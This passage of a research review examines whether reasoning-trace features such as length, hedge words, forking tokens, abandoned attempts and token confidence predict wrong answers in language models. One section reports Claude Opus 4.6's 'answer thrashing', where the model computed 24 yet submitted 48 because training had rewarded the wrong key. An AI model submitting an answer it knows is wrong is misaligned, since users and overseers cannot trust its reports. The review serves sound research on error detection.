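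The researchers recorded the entropy at each step of a trace, using only the 30 most probable tokens to save computation. They then averaged the entropy for each word across all its occurrences. For each model and dataset, they kept the 50 words with the highest averages, excluding any that appeared in fewer than 20 responses. For Skywork-OR1, the average was 1.19 for "wait" and 1.16 for "maybe", which is about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely words. "Sometimes", "Another" and "Perhaps" also ranked high.

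The number of forking tokens in a trace was closely related to its length. In the reasoning models, the median rank correlation over the ten datasets was well above 0.8, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the traces identically. The count also predicted errors about as well as length did. For OpenThinker2, it had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length, and adding the two measures together gave 0.739.

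Counting a single word can work almost as well. The best word for each dataset averaged 0.724 for OpenThinker2, and on seven of the ten datasets that word was "maybe". For Skywork-OR1, the best word averaged 0.702, slightly above length at 0.693, and it was most often "perhaps". These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the answer key to pick the best of 50 words for each dataset. But a fixed list of six words ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or") performed about as well as length across the four reasoning models, although the researchers chose the list after seeing which words did best.

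Wrong answers may take longer because a word like "wait" often begins a new check or a new approach, which takes more tokens. A model that is undecided between two answers would start these more often, so its trace would be longer, and its answer would also be less reliable.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because longer traces contain more of almost every common word. Even a count of "the" would probably predict errors. Devic and colleagues found that the AUROC rose as they added more forking tokens to the count, until it matched that of length. Each word may carry information about doubt, or counting more words may simply give a better estimate of length. A stronger test would compare traces of equal length, as is usually done for hedges.

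High entropy alone is also not enough to make a word's count a useful signal. The top words for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have average entropies above 2, higher than any in Skywork-OR1, but counting them gave an AUROC of only 0.586. The top three are "Among", "Considering" and "Based". The choice between these words mostly affects how a sentence is phrased, and the answer may be the same either way. The signal seems to depend on whether the choice of word could lead to a different answer.

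### Attempts that continue without success

Wrong answers could take longer even if nothing in the text reflected doubt, because an attempt can stop once it finds the right answer. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of finding the right answer in each 1,000 tokens and stops as soon as it does. If it hasn't found the right answer after 5,000 tokens, it gives a wrong one. About 83% of attempts succeed, with an average length of about 2,300 tokens, while every failure takes 5,000. Length is then a very good predictor of whether an answer is right, even though the extra tokens never do any harm. Stopping every attempt at 3,000 tokens would lower accuracy to about 66%.

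This pattern depends on the solver continuing without making progress, and people often stop. Wang compared the six reasoning models with people on H-ARC and two other tasks, using data released by de Varda and colleagues. The human data for H-ARC cover 4,091 attempts. Models tended to produce longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlation was weak, at 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the model.

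On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were shorter than their failed ones. The estimated differences were in the same directions on INTUIT, a set of short scenarios that test physical and social intuition, though the human difference there could be due to chance.

Some people who failed H-ARC tasks stopped early, while others worked for a long time. The median number of edits to the answer grid was 16 in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halved the time gap between successful and failed attempts, so part of the extra time on successful attempts went into more editing.

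Results are less clear on the third task, Cortes, which tests reasoning about relations between items. The models' successful traces were longer than their failed ones on the same item when Wang analyzed the models separately, the same pattern as in people. But the failed traces were longer when Wang analyzed models and people together on the 58 items they shared. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither result is reliable.

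Wang explains the contrast with a rule from research on decision-making, which is to continue as long as the expected improvement from another step exceeds its cost:

E[V(next state) − V(current state)] > κ,

where V is the value of stopping with the best answer available and κ is the cost of the step. A person's time has other uses, so κ is well above zero. In plain reinforcement learning, the reward for a right answer is the same after 1,000 tokens as after 20,000. Even a small chance of a better answer could therefore make it worthwhile to continue. This would explain why models persist, but the data can't confirm it, because they don't show how much a model's chance of success improved as it wrote.

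### Does longer reasoning cause errors?

Making a model write more should reduce its accuracy if length itself causes errors, but not if long traces are only a symptom of a failing attempt. Experiments that force models to reason for longer suggest that accuracy drops in some cases and not in others, depending on the task and the amount of extra text.

A moderate amount of reasoning helps on many questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with no reasoning tokens to 41.4% with an average of 477. On FRAMES, another set of factual questions, it rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Reasoning also raised the other tested models' accuracy on both datasets, but these averages don't show whether it helps when a model already knows the answer.

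Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models reason for much longer. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, they removed the end marker, added the word "Wait" and let it continue. They tested three small R1-Distill models on three mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by about 16,000 tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy rose slightly from 83.2% with ordinary reasoning, then fell to 78.3% at about 16,100 tokens.

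Ghosal and colleagues also sampled several final answers after each added "Wait" and measured their entropy. On GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by the time traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. Forcing the model to reason longer made its answers less consistent, so longer reasoning can increase uncertainty as well as reflect it.

They argue that even the early gain is an illusion that comes from more varied answers. In their simplified model, answers lie along a line and follow a bell curve, and the reward follows another bell curve. If d is the distance between the two peaks and V is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is proportional to

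(1 / √V) × exp(−d² / 2V).

This rises until V equals d² and then falls. If the model usually gives a wrong answer, more variety at first makes it more likely to hit the right one. With too much variety, its answers spread so widely that it hits the right one less often.

The model explains the later decline better than the early gain. When Ghosal and colleagues used the same number of tokens for separate attempts and took a majority vote, the 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose to more than 90%. Its most common answer was thus already right on most problems, so more variety would usually move it away from the right answer. The rise to 87.3% therefore probably includes some real corrections.

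Forcing a finished model to continue is also artificial. A model that had a right answer after 385 tokens has little useful to add, and repeated "Wait" prompts imply that something is wrong. The decline shows that extra text can cause errors, but not that it caused the errors in traces that were long without forcing.

Gema and colleagues come closer to separating the two by testing the same questions in two setups. In one, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let each model decide how long to reason and ranked its five responses by length. When they set the amount, each group included attempts that were going well and attempts that were going badly. When they ranked by length, attempts that ran into trouble tended to fall toward the long end.

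On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell more consistently as natural length increased than as requested length increased, where the results were mixed. This suggests that many traces were long because the attempt had already gone wrong. The shortest traces tended to work through the clues systematically, while the longest often tested one possibility after another and repeatedly expressed doubt about earlier deductions.

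But requested reasoning did cause errors on some very easy questions. In one task, the prompt mentions two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without extended reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% of the time with the longest reasoning, because it tried to use the irrelevant numbers. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural responses to 30% in its longest, but there was no such fall when the researchers requested more reasoning.

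The requests changed actual length only modestly, which could explain some of the differences between the setups. Wang proposes a cleaner experiment: randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem, then asking for an answer in the same way each time. If accuracy rose with the budget, long failures would be a side effect of a policy that helps overall. If accuracy leveled off while traces kept growing, most of the extra text would be wasted.

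### Running out of tokens

Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove the effect of output limits, because the longest attempts at each problem are the ones that hit the limit and count as errors.

The token limit can also obscure why an attempt failed. Yi and colleagues show a response from the 1.5B model that broke down into disconnected words and repetitions of "Wait" under a 16,000-token budget. A higher limit would probably not have helped. Excluding every attempt that reached the limit would therefore discard real failures along with attempts that were cut off before they could succeed. Rerunning the same problems with a much higher limit is a better check because it shows which attempts only needed more tokens.

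## Do hedging, self-correction and abandoned attempts say more than length?

Devic and colleagues found that counts of forking tokens predicted errors about as well as trace length did. But longer traces contain more of almost every word, so the counts may only reflect length. The same doubt applies to counts of hedges, self-corrections and abandoned attempts.

Hedging, self-correction and abandoned attempts are worth using as signals only if they predict errors better than length does, or improve predictions when combined with it, because a token count is easier to get than the text of a trace.

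### Taking length out of a hedge count

To length-adjust a hedge count, a researcher first fits a line that predicts the number of hedges in a trace from its length. The next step is to subtract the predicted number from the actual one:

adjusted count = h − (a + bL),

where h is the number of hedges, L is the length, and a and b are the values that give the best fit. The remainder shows whether a trace has more or fewer hedges than is usual for its length. The researcher then computes the AUROC of the remainder. If it stays high, the hedges carry information that length doesn't. If it drops to about 0.5, the original count worked only because long traces contain more hedges.

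Dividing the count by the length is simpler, but it doesn't always remove all of the effect of length. Suppose a model hedges little at the start of a trace and more later, so that the average count is three hedges per 1,000 tokens, minus four from the total. An average trace then has two hedges if it is 2,000 tokens long (1 per 1,000) and 26 if it is 10,000 tokens long (2.6 per 1,000). The longer trace has a higher density, but the adjusted count is zero for both because each has the average number of hedges for its length.

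*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), by Vashurin and colleagues, proposes a straight-line correction of this kind for uncertainty scores in general, but warns that a straight line may fit multi-step reasoning poorly. Althoubi therefore replaced each value with its rank among all the traces before fitting the line. As a check, Althoubi applied the same procedure to length itself and got exactly 0.5.

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the hedge count had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500 before the adjustment and 0.474 after it. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are "length wearing a semantic costume". In a second comparison, the raw count scored 0.815 and hedges per unit of length scored 0.611. The lower score is still above chance, so hedge density may carry a little information of its own, or it may still partly reflect length, as in the example above.

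The adjustment gave a strange result for Gemma-3-12B, whose score fell from 0.467 to 0.148. This is more likely to be because the model, which has no reasoning mode, rarely hedges than because its wrong answers have far fewer hedges than right ones of the same length. If most of its responses contain no hedges but the line predicts slightly more hedges for longer ones, the longest responses fall furthest below the prediction, and the adjusted score ranks responses by length in reverse. Length alone scores 0.893 for this model on MATH-500, so a perfect reversal would score 0.107, close to what Althoubi found. The adjustment is more trustworthy when a feature is common at every length, as hedges probably are in Qwen3-8B's much longer traces.

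Althoubi also fitted a formula that combines six signals, including length, the hedge count and the agreement among a model's eight attempts. The hedge count had a weight close to zero in seven of the eight models, which Althoubi takes as separate evidence that the count only repeats the information in length. But agreement had by far the largest weight in most models and may have left little for any other signal to add. Even length had almost no weight in Qwen3-8B with reasoning on.

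Hedges can still reflect something inside the model. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to words for doubt. When they pushed the activity along those directions, the model could hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. So doubt words are connected to a state that affects the model's behavior, but if that state mostly makes traces longer, detecting it would add little for someone who already knows the length.

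### Comparing traces of similar length

Althoubi's result comes from one model on one benchmark, with all the problems pooled. Wang compared traces on the same item, controlling for their length and for which model wrote them. On the H-ARC visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. This is evidence that hedging can help identify wrong answers on some tasks even after accounting for length, although the comparison is again between different models.

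On Cortes, the test of relations between items, wrong traces were more repetitive than correct ones. Five-word sequences recurred at a rate 7.4 percentage points higher, and the vocabulary was less varied. Wang reports no comparable difference in hedging on Cortes, and none in explicit self-corrections such as "scratch that" on either task. The Cortes result is uncertain because the models made so few errors on that test.

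Self-correction may be a poor signal. Catching a mistake probably improves the answer, but a model that makes more mistakes also has more to catch, and a count of corrections doesn't separate these two effects.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) grouped responses by length and compared right and wrong ones within each group. In every group, wrong responses recalculated numbers more often per 100 words. They also contradicted themselves more often, though that difference was smaller. Recalculating the same quantity is a more specific signal than writing "maybe", since it suggests that the model got a result it couldn't reconcile with the rest of its work.

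Grouping traces by length doesn't completely remove the effect of length, because traces in the same group still differ in length. In *UMAS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in systems of several language-model agents, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.663 across 20 settings. When the researchers divided each setting's questions into quarters by length and scored each quarter separately, length still scored 0.560. A feature with a similar score within quarters might therefore only reflect length.

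Counts of answer changes, like counts of hedges, need to be adjusted for length, because each guess takes text to write and reject. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, the median length of traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 252 tokens for those with no intermediate guesses and more than 1,000 for those with more than six.

### Doubt weighed against checking

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, start from the idea that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work. Their Hedge-to-Verify Ratio is

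HVR = h / (v + 1),

where h is the number of hedges and v is the number of words or phrases that indicate checking, such as "verify" or "let me check". Adding one avoids division by zero. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, while one with six hedges and eleven checks scores 0.5. A higher ratio suggests that the answer is less reliable.

Models express doubt in different ways, so Pandey and colleagues made separate word lists for each one. They first asked several language models for words that express uncertainty or describe checking, and kept those that most of the models suggested. They then collected phrases of up to three words from 90 traces by the model under study. Using a separate model that represents meanings as lists of numbers, they added each phrase to the uncertainty list or the checking list, whichever was closer in meaning. If the difference was small, they left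 the phrase off both. This method doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

They tested seven models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Four gave full reasoning traces, while the other three (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) gave only summaries. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Signal | All 21 combinations of model and benchmark | 12 with full traces | 9 with summaries |
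| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| HVR | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Length + stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| HVR + stated confidence | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |

HVR beat length in 10 of the 12 cases with full traces. This would be unlikely if HVR only tracked length, so it probably contains information that length doesn't. With summaries, the two were about equally good. Adding HVR to stated confidence worked better than adding length on full traces but slightly worse on summaries, and the overall difference could be due to chance.

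Pandey and colleagues didn't adjust HVR for length, and taking a ratio doesn't remove the effect of length. In a trace with no checking words, HVR equals the raw hedge count. Even when hedges and checks grow at the same rate, HVR rises, from 0.67 for a trace with two of each to 0.95 for a trace with 20 of each. The formula also ignores order, so a check at the start of a trace offsets a doubt at the end, even if the model never resolved that doubt.

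They found no hedges in 25.4% of the traces, and 96.1% of the answers from those traces were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. One of the researchers reviewed the 54 answers marked wrong, judged that only eight were clear mistakes, and attributed the rest to grading problems or ambiguous questions. This review could only raise the measured accuracy, because nobody checked the answers marked right for mistakes.

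Traces without hedges are also likely to be short, and Zhai and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-Thinking was more accurate on its shortest traces than on the rest. Picking the shortest traces might therefore work almost as well as picking those without hedges, though the models and benchmarks differ and Pandey and colleagues don't report that comparison. Among traces with at least one hedge, HVR scored 0.698, below stated confidence at 0.718. Much of HVR's strength therefore seems to come from whether a trace contains any hedges.

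The share of traces with no hedges also varies widely by model, from 53.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries to 0.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Only four of the seven Gemini answers with hedge-free summaries were right. All the questions had a fixed answer format, mostly multiple choice, so the ratio remains untested on longer open-ended work.

### Attempts that the model abandons

If failed attempts make traces long, length should not predict errors among traces that follow the same reasoning plan. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tests something close to this. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. Among traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how many words they used, the relationship fell to about zero. The released R1-Distill models were an exception, since they were slightly more accurate when they used more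 words for the same plan.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured failed attempts directly. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet each trace and asked for a graph of its reasoning. Every distinct step becomes a point in the graph, and an arrow connects it to each later step that uses its result. If the trace tries substitution, gives up and returns to the original equation, the new attempt branches off from the equation and the substitution steps form a dead end. Claude also colors each step as successful or failed. The failed-step fraction is

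FSF = failed steps ÷ all steps.

A trace with 16 steps, four of them in abandoned attempts, has a failed-step fraction of 0.25. A step counts as failed if the model dropped the attempt it belongs to, whether or not the step itself was wrong. A model that confidently follows a misconception to a wrong answer can therefore have a fraction of zero.

Feng and colleagues studied ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. To control for question difficulty, they subtracted each question's average from the values for its individual traces, then measured the correlation with correctness.

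Lower failed-step fractions correlated with correct answers in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Shorter traces also correlated with correct answers in most models, but less consistently. When review (text that checks, restates or goes back over earlier work) made up a larger share of a trace, accuracy was lower in most models, but higher for Claude 3.7 on mathematics.

The review result is in some tension with HVR, which counts checking in an answer's favor. This may be because Feng and colleagues' category includes going back to undo failed work, while HVR compares the number of checks with the number of doubts. Another possibility is that checking helps some models and indicates difficulty in others, so a ratio that works for one model might need to change for another.

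In a second test, the researchers drew 64 attempts at each question and selected the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, this raised every tested model's accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over picking an attempt at random. Picking the shortest attempt helped most models, but not gpt-oss-120b. The failed-step fraction must therefore carry information besides length, at least for that model.

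This selection test is better evidence of prediction than of causation, although Feng and colleagues call it causal. Choosing among finished attempts doesn't show what would have happened if one of them had contained fewer failures. They came closer to a causal test by editing traces. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, cut each one off at the end of a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch removed, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

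| Model and cutoff point | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the rejected attempt, which can still influence a model after it goes back to an earlier step. For DeepSeek-R1, summarizing the branch worked almost as well as removing it, which suggests that the long text of the failed attempt did more harm than the information kept in the summary. Summarizing helped gpt-oss-120b much less at the first failed branch.

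The choice of traces could explain part of the gain. All of them had ended in wrong answers, so going back to an earlier point and continuing from there might raise accuracy even if the failed branch did no harm. Removing an equally long stretch of successful steps from the same traces would show how much of the gain is specific to failed branches. The editing result is still stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text and observed a different outcome.

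The failed-step fraction is more likely than hedge counts to add information beyond length. It compares attempts at the same question, it is a share rather than a count, and it works for a model where length doesn't. But Feng and colleagues didn't test it with length held constant, so how much it adds is unknown. It also requires a second language model to read every trace in full. That model could check the answer instead, and anyone choosing between the two methods would need to know which works better.

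### "Answer thrashing" in Claude Opus 4.6

Erratic reasoning can also have a cause unrelated to the question's difficulty. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing and behavior, describes cases during training in which the model went back and forth between two answers. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24, but kept writing 48. It noted the error ("I keep writing 48 by accident"), corrected itself, and wrote 48 again. It calculated 24 one last time, then submitted 48 as its final answer.

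Anthropic often saw this on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. Here, training had rewarded 48 more highly, so the model had apparently learned to give that answer even though it calculated a different one. Anthropic found support for this explanation in the model's internal activity. It traced the answer to a component associated with saying "48", which was already active while the model was still reading the problem.

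The model could solve the problem, so the trace was a real warning of something other than difficulty, and more reasoning would not have removed the learned answer. A developer could use traces like this to find mistakes in an answer key. Length alone could not distinguish those mistakes from ordinary difficult problems. Searching for hedges might also miss the pattern, since much of the transcript consists of firm statements that contradict each other.

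Anthropic did not see this kind of apparent distress in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training. It also found that an internal feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in cases of answer thrashing, and also in many long traces that showed no distress. That feature alone would therefore not have separated answer thrashing from other long reasoning.

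## Do token probabilities along the trace say more than length?

Counting hedges or abandoned attempts requires the text of a trace. Someone who runs an open model can also record the probability of each token, which might reveal doubt that the text doesn't express. But a longer trace can contain more low-probability tokens, just as it can contain more hedges, so token probabilities must also be compared with length.

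### From single tokens to a curve

Devic and colleagues found forking tokens using entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. If the most likely token at one point in a trace has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If the four probabilities at another point are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.28.

A researcher can record the entropy at every token and plot it as a curve along the trace. The raw curve is jagged because the model may be almost certain of the second half of a word but very uncertain about the next word. Averaging neighboring values smooths the curve. The researcher can then score the trace with a few numbers, such as the curve's overall average, its slope, or the average entropy of its most uncertain stretch.

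### The slope of the curve

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each curve with five numbers, together called an uncertainty trace profile. They are the curve's averages over its first quarter, middle half and last quarter, the slope of its best-fitting straight line, and how closely it follows that line.

The paper uses three measures of uncertainty: entropy; p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token; and an estimate of how much a token's probability would change if the model's weights were slightly different. The first two can disagree. In an example from the paper, one token has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05 is spread evenly over 49,999 tokens. The entropy is about 0.74, slightly more than the 0.69 for an even split between two tokens, even though the model strongly favors one token. But p(1 −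 p) is much lower in the example than for the even split, at about 0.05 compared with 0.25.

Applying each measure to both the next token and the model's eventual answer gives six curves, and so 30 numbers per trace. The researchers trained a simple classifier on graded traces to predict from these numbers whether an answer was right, then tested it on unseen traces. The table shows its AUROCs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and ProntoQA, a set of short logic puzzles that use unlikely words.

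| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The best score, 0.807, comes from a very small model without reasoning training, and the same model scores close to chance on ProntoQA. Much of the method may also be unnecessary, since using only the five numbers for next-token entropy gave 0.788 for that model on GSM8K.

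In most cases, uncertainty was higher throughout the wrong traces and fell less as they went on. *ERR+* (2026) describes the same pattern in several reasoning models on mathematics, with entropy dropping after an early exploratory phase in correct traces and staying high in wrong ones. The straightness of the decline seems less useful, because correct traces followed a straight line more closely than wrong ones in Llama 3.1 but less closely in the reasoning models.

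On the third measure, the steps of wrong traces looked less familiar from training than those of correct traces, but the wrong answers looked more familiar than the right ones. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the model takes poorly supported steps toward an answer that resembles its training data. This depends on an approximation that they can't fully verify, but it would help explain confident wrong answers.

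The profiles scored up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens, which the researchers take to mean that errors are detectable early. However, ordinary models solve these problems in few tokens. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) reports an average of 235 tokens for a larger Qwen2.5 model, so the first 300 tokens may be the whole trace for many questions.

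A bigger problem is that Grünefeld and colleagues don't compare the profiles with trace length, which a profile may indirectly reveal. If entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the slope is −0.005 per token over 100 tokens but −0.0005 over 1,000. Unless the researchers rescaled the slope, the classifier could have used it to tell short traces from long ones. Each model also answered each question only once, so the scores may partly reflect which questions are hard.

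### Does doubt about the answer keep falling?

Next-token entropy can be high just because there are several ways to phrase a sentence. Zhao avoids this by measuring uncertainty about the final answer. After each step of a solution, the model completes the rest five times, and Zhao computes the entropy of the five answers. The entropy is zero if all five agree, and 0.67 if three are 18 and two are 24.

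A solution counts as "monotone" if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. An easy question on which the completions agree from the start also qualifies, because the entropy may stay flat. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, 221 solutions were monotone, and 68.8% of those were right, compared with 46.8% of the rest. The total drop in entropy was almost unrelated to correctness. On MATH-500, 63.7% of monotone solutions were right, compared with 30.4% of the rest and only 9.7% of those with three or more rises.

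Longer solutions have more chances for a rise. In the pilot, 81% of solutions with up to three steps were monotone, but only 65% of those with six or more. Zhao therefore removed the part of both monotonicity and correctness that the number of steps could predict, and correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.179, so monotonicity accounts for about 3% of the remaining variation in correctness.

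The correlation was only 0.200 before the adjustment, so length explains little of it. But the number of steps was only weakly related to correctness in this sample (0.101), so there was little for the adjustment to remove. MATH-500 would be a harder test, but Zhao reports the adjustment only for the pilot.

There are other reasons not to rely much on the pilot. The model solved 63% of the pilot's problems, compared with about 90% of the full GSM8K test set, and Zhao doesn't explain the difference. When Zhao repeated the experiment with three other random seeds, the accuracy gap between monotone and other solutions shrank from 22 points to an average of 9.

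Monotonicity also has little practical advantage over counting steps. The two ranked answers by trustworthiness equally well on average over all possible cutoffs. When 74% of answers were kept, monotonicity gave 68.8% accuracy and preferring shorter solutions gave 65.6%. The extra completions needed for monotonicity bring the total to about 1,500 tokens per question. Three complete attempts used 831 tokens, and keeping the questions on which the attempts agreed most gave 70.6% accuracy at the same cutoff.

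### DeepConf's confidence scores

The best-known method based on token probabilities is DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. It starts from a confidence value for each token,

C = −(1/k) × Σ ln(pⱼ),

where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens, typically 20. The formula looks backward at first, since it gives high values when most of the probabilities are small. But if one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 must have very little, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. With k = 4, the distributions in the entropy example score 3.46 and 1.51, so the more certain one has the higher confidence.

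Average confidence over a whole trace can hide a stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore average confidence over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. They can then score a trace by the average confidence in its lowest window ("lowest group confidence"), its lowest 10% of windows, or its last 2,048 tokens.

They mainly use the scores to filter or weight votes among many attempts at one problem. On problems from the HMMT 2025 competition, a plain vote among 512 attempts by an 8B DeepSeek model was right 69.6% of the time. Counting only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings raised this to 83.9%. The same filter did not help Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.9%. So confidence can identify better attempts for some models, but these comparisons don't show whether picking the shortest attempts would have worked as well.

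### An audit against plain length

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested DeepConf's lowest group confidence directly against length. R1-Distill-1.5B made 16 attempts at each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The AUROCs exclude attempts that hit the limit before answering, so the cutoff can't have produced the result. The table gives within-problem AUROCs, with shorter traces and higher confidence treated as signs of a correct answer.

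| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace length | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length-adjusted | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length was clearly better than the confidence score on MATH-500 and about equal to it on GSM8K. After the length adjustment, the confidence score was no better than chance on either benchmark, and average confidence over the whole trace was no longer useful.

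According to Mallappa, the measure is linked to length because it uses a minimum. The coldest day in ten years is usually colder than the coldest day in one year, even if the climate hasn't changed. Similarly, a longer trace has more windows, so it is more likely to contain one with a very low value.

If each token's confidence were independent of the others, averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly remove this effect, because it would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 45 (the square root of 2,048). But confidence stays high or low over long stretches, and a moving average preserves this slow drift. When Mallappa extended the measured part of long MATH-500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the drift, it fell by only 0.15. In an artificial signal with the same pattern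 of slow and fast variation, but otherwise random, it fell by 1.10, so chance drift alone can account for the whole decline.

This explanation works less well for GSM8K, where 75% of the attempts with answers are shorter than one window. For those attempts, the lowest window's confidence is the average confidence of the whole trace. Average confidence also fell with length on GSM8K, even among correct answers, so something other than taking the minimum must link confidence to length there.

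Mallappa found a small signal that length doesn't explain. Confidence fluctuated more from one token to the next in wrong attempts. After the length adjustment, a score based on these fast fluctuations had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks. A trained combination of fast and slow fluctuations reached 0.60 on GSM8K but only 0.51 on MATH-500. Combining the fast-fluctuation score with length worked no better than length alone.

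Words such as "wait" may partly explain the fluctuations. Confidence dropped sharply at these words and took about 50 tokens to recover. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong attempts, but wrong attempts contained more of the words. On MATH-500, they appeared 6.7 times per 1,000 tokens in wrong attempts and 5.8 times in right ones. On GSM8K, the rates were 7.7 and 6.9. This suggests that the frequency of these words gives a little information about whether an attempt is right, even among attempts at the same problem, although the MATH-500 difference is barely distinguishable from chance.

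The audit covers only one small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers. The 95% interval for the adjusted score on MATH-500 runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so a modest signal remains possible. Mallappa also notes that DeepConf's reported gains come from much larger models on harder problems.

A fixed summary such as the minimum may also discard useful information in the curve. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network on the confidence curves of the same 1.5B model. It predicted correctness better than DeepConf's tail score on three benchmarks, and stretches near the end of a trace were generally the most informative. But the scores it beat were other confidence scores. A network trained on these curves could also learn patterns typical of long traces, so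 it needs the same adjustment for length.

### Stopping attempts early

DeepConf can also use fewer tokens by stopping an attempt as soon as its windowed confidence drops below a threshold. Mallappa simulated this by letting four attempts per problem finish, using them to set the normal level of confidence, and then monitoring the other 12. Stopped attempts were not counted in the vote.

Stopping attempts this way was no better than running fewer of them. On MATH-500, with half the compute needed to run all 16 attempts to the end, running fewer gave 90.0% accuracy and the best detector gave 88.4%. With 70% of the compute, running fewer gave 90.8%, CUSUM (a standard statistical test for a sustained drop) gave 89.4%, and DeepConf's window gave 88.7%. On GSM8K, all of these methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using between 40% and 70% of the compute. Mallappa says the experiment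 can't detect differences smaller than about one point.

Cutting every attempt off at a fixed number of tokens did far worse on both benchmarks, even though length was the best way to rank finished attempts on MATH-500. Long attempts are more likely to be wrong than short ones at the same problem, but many are right, and a cap removes their votes too. The result depends on where the cap is. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that on two years of AIME problems, discarding finished traces over 12,000 words worked better than no limit, but much tighter limits quickly became harmful.

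### Lengthening a trace without adding information

Braun and colleagues studied three larger models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Mistral's Magistral 1.1. On four benchmarks, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. These ratios combine all three models, whose typical trace lengths and accuracies differ, so part of the gap may reflect which model wrote the trace. The lengths of right and wrong traces also overlapped considerably.

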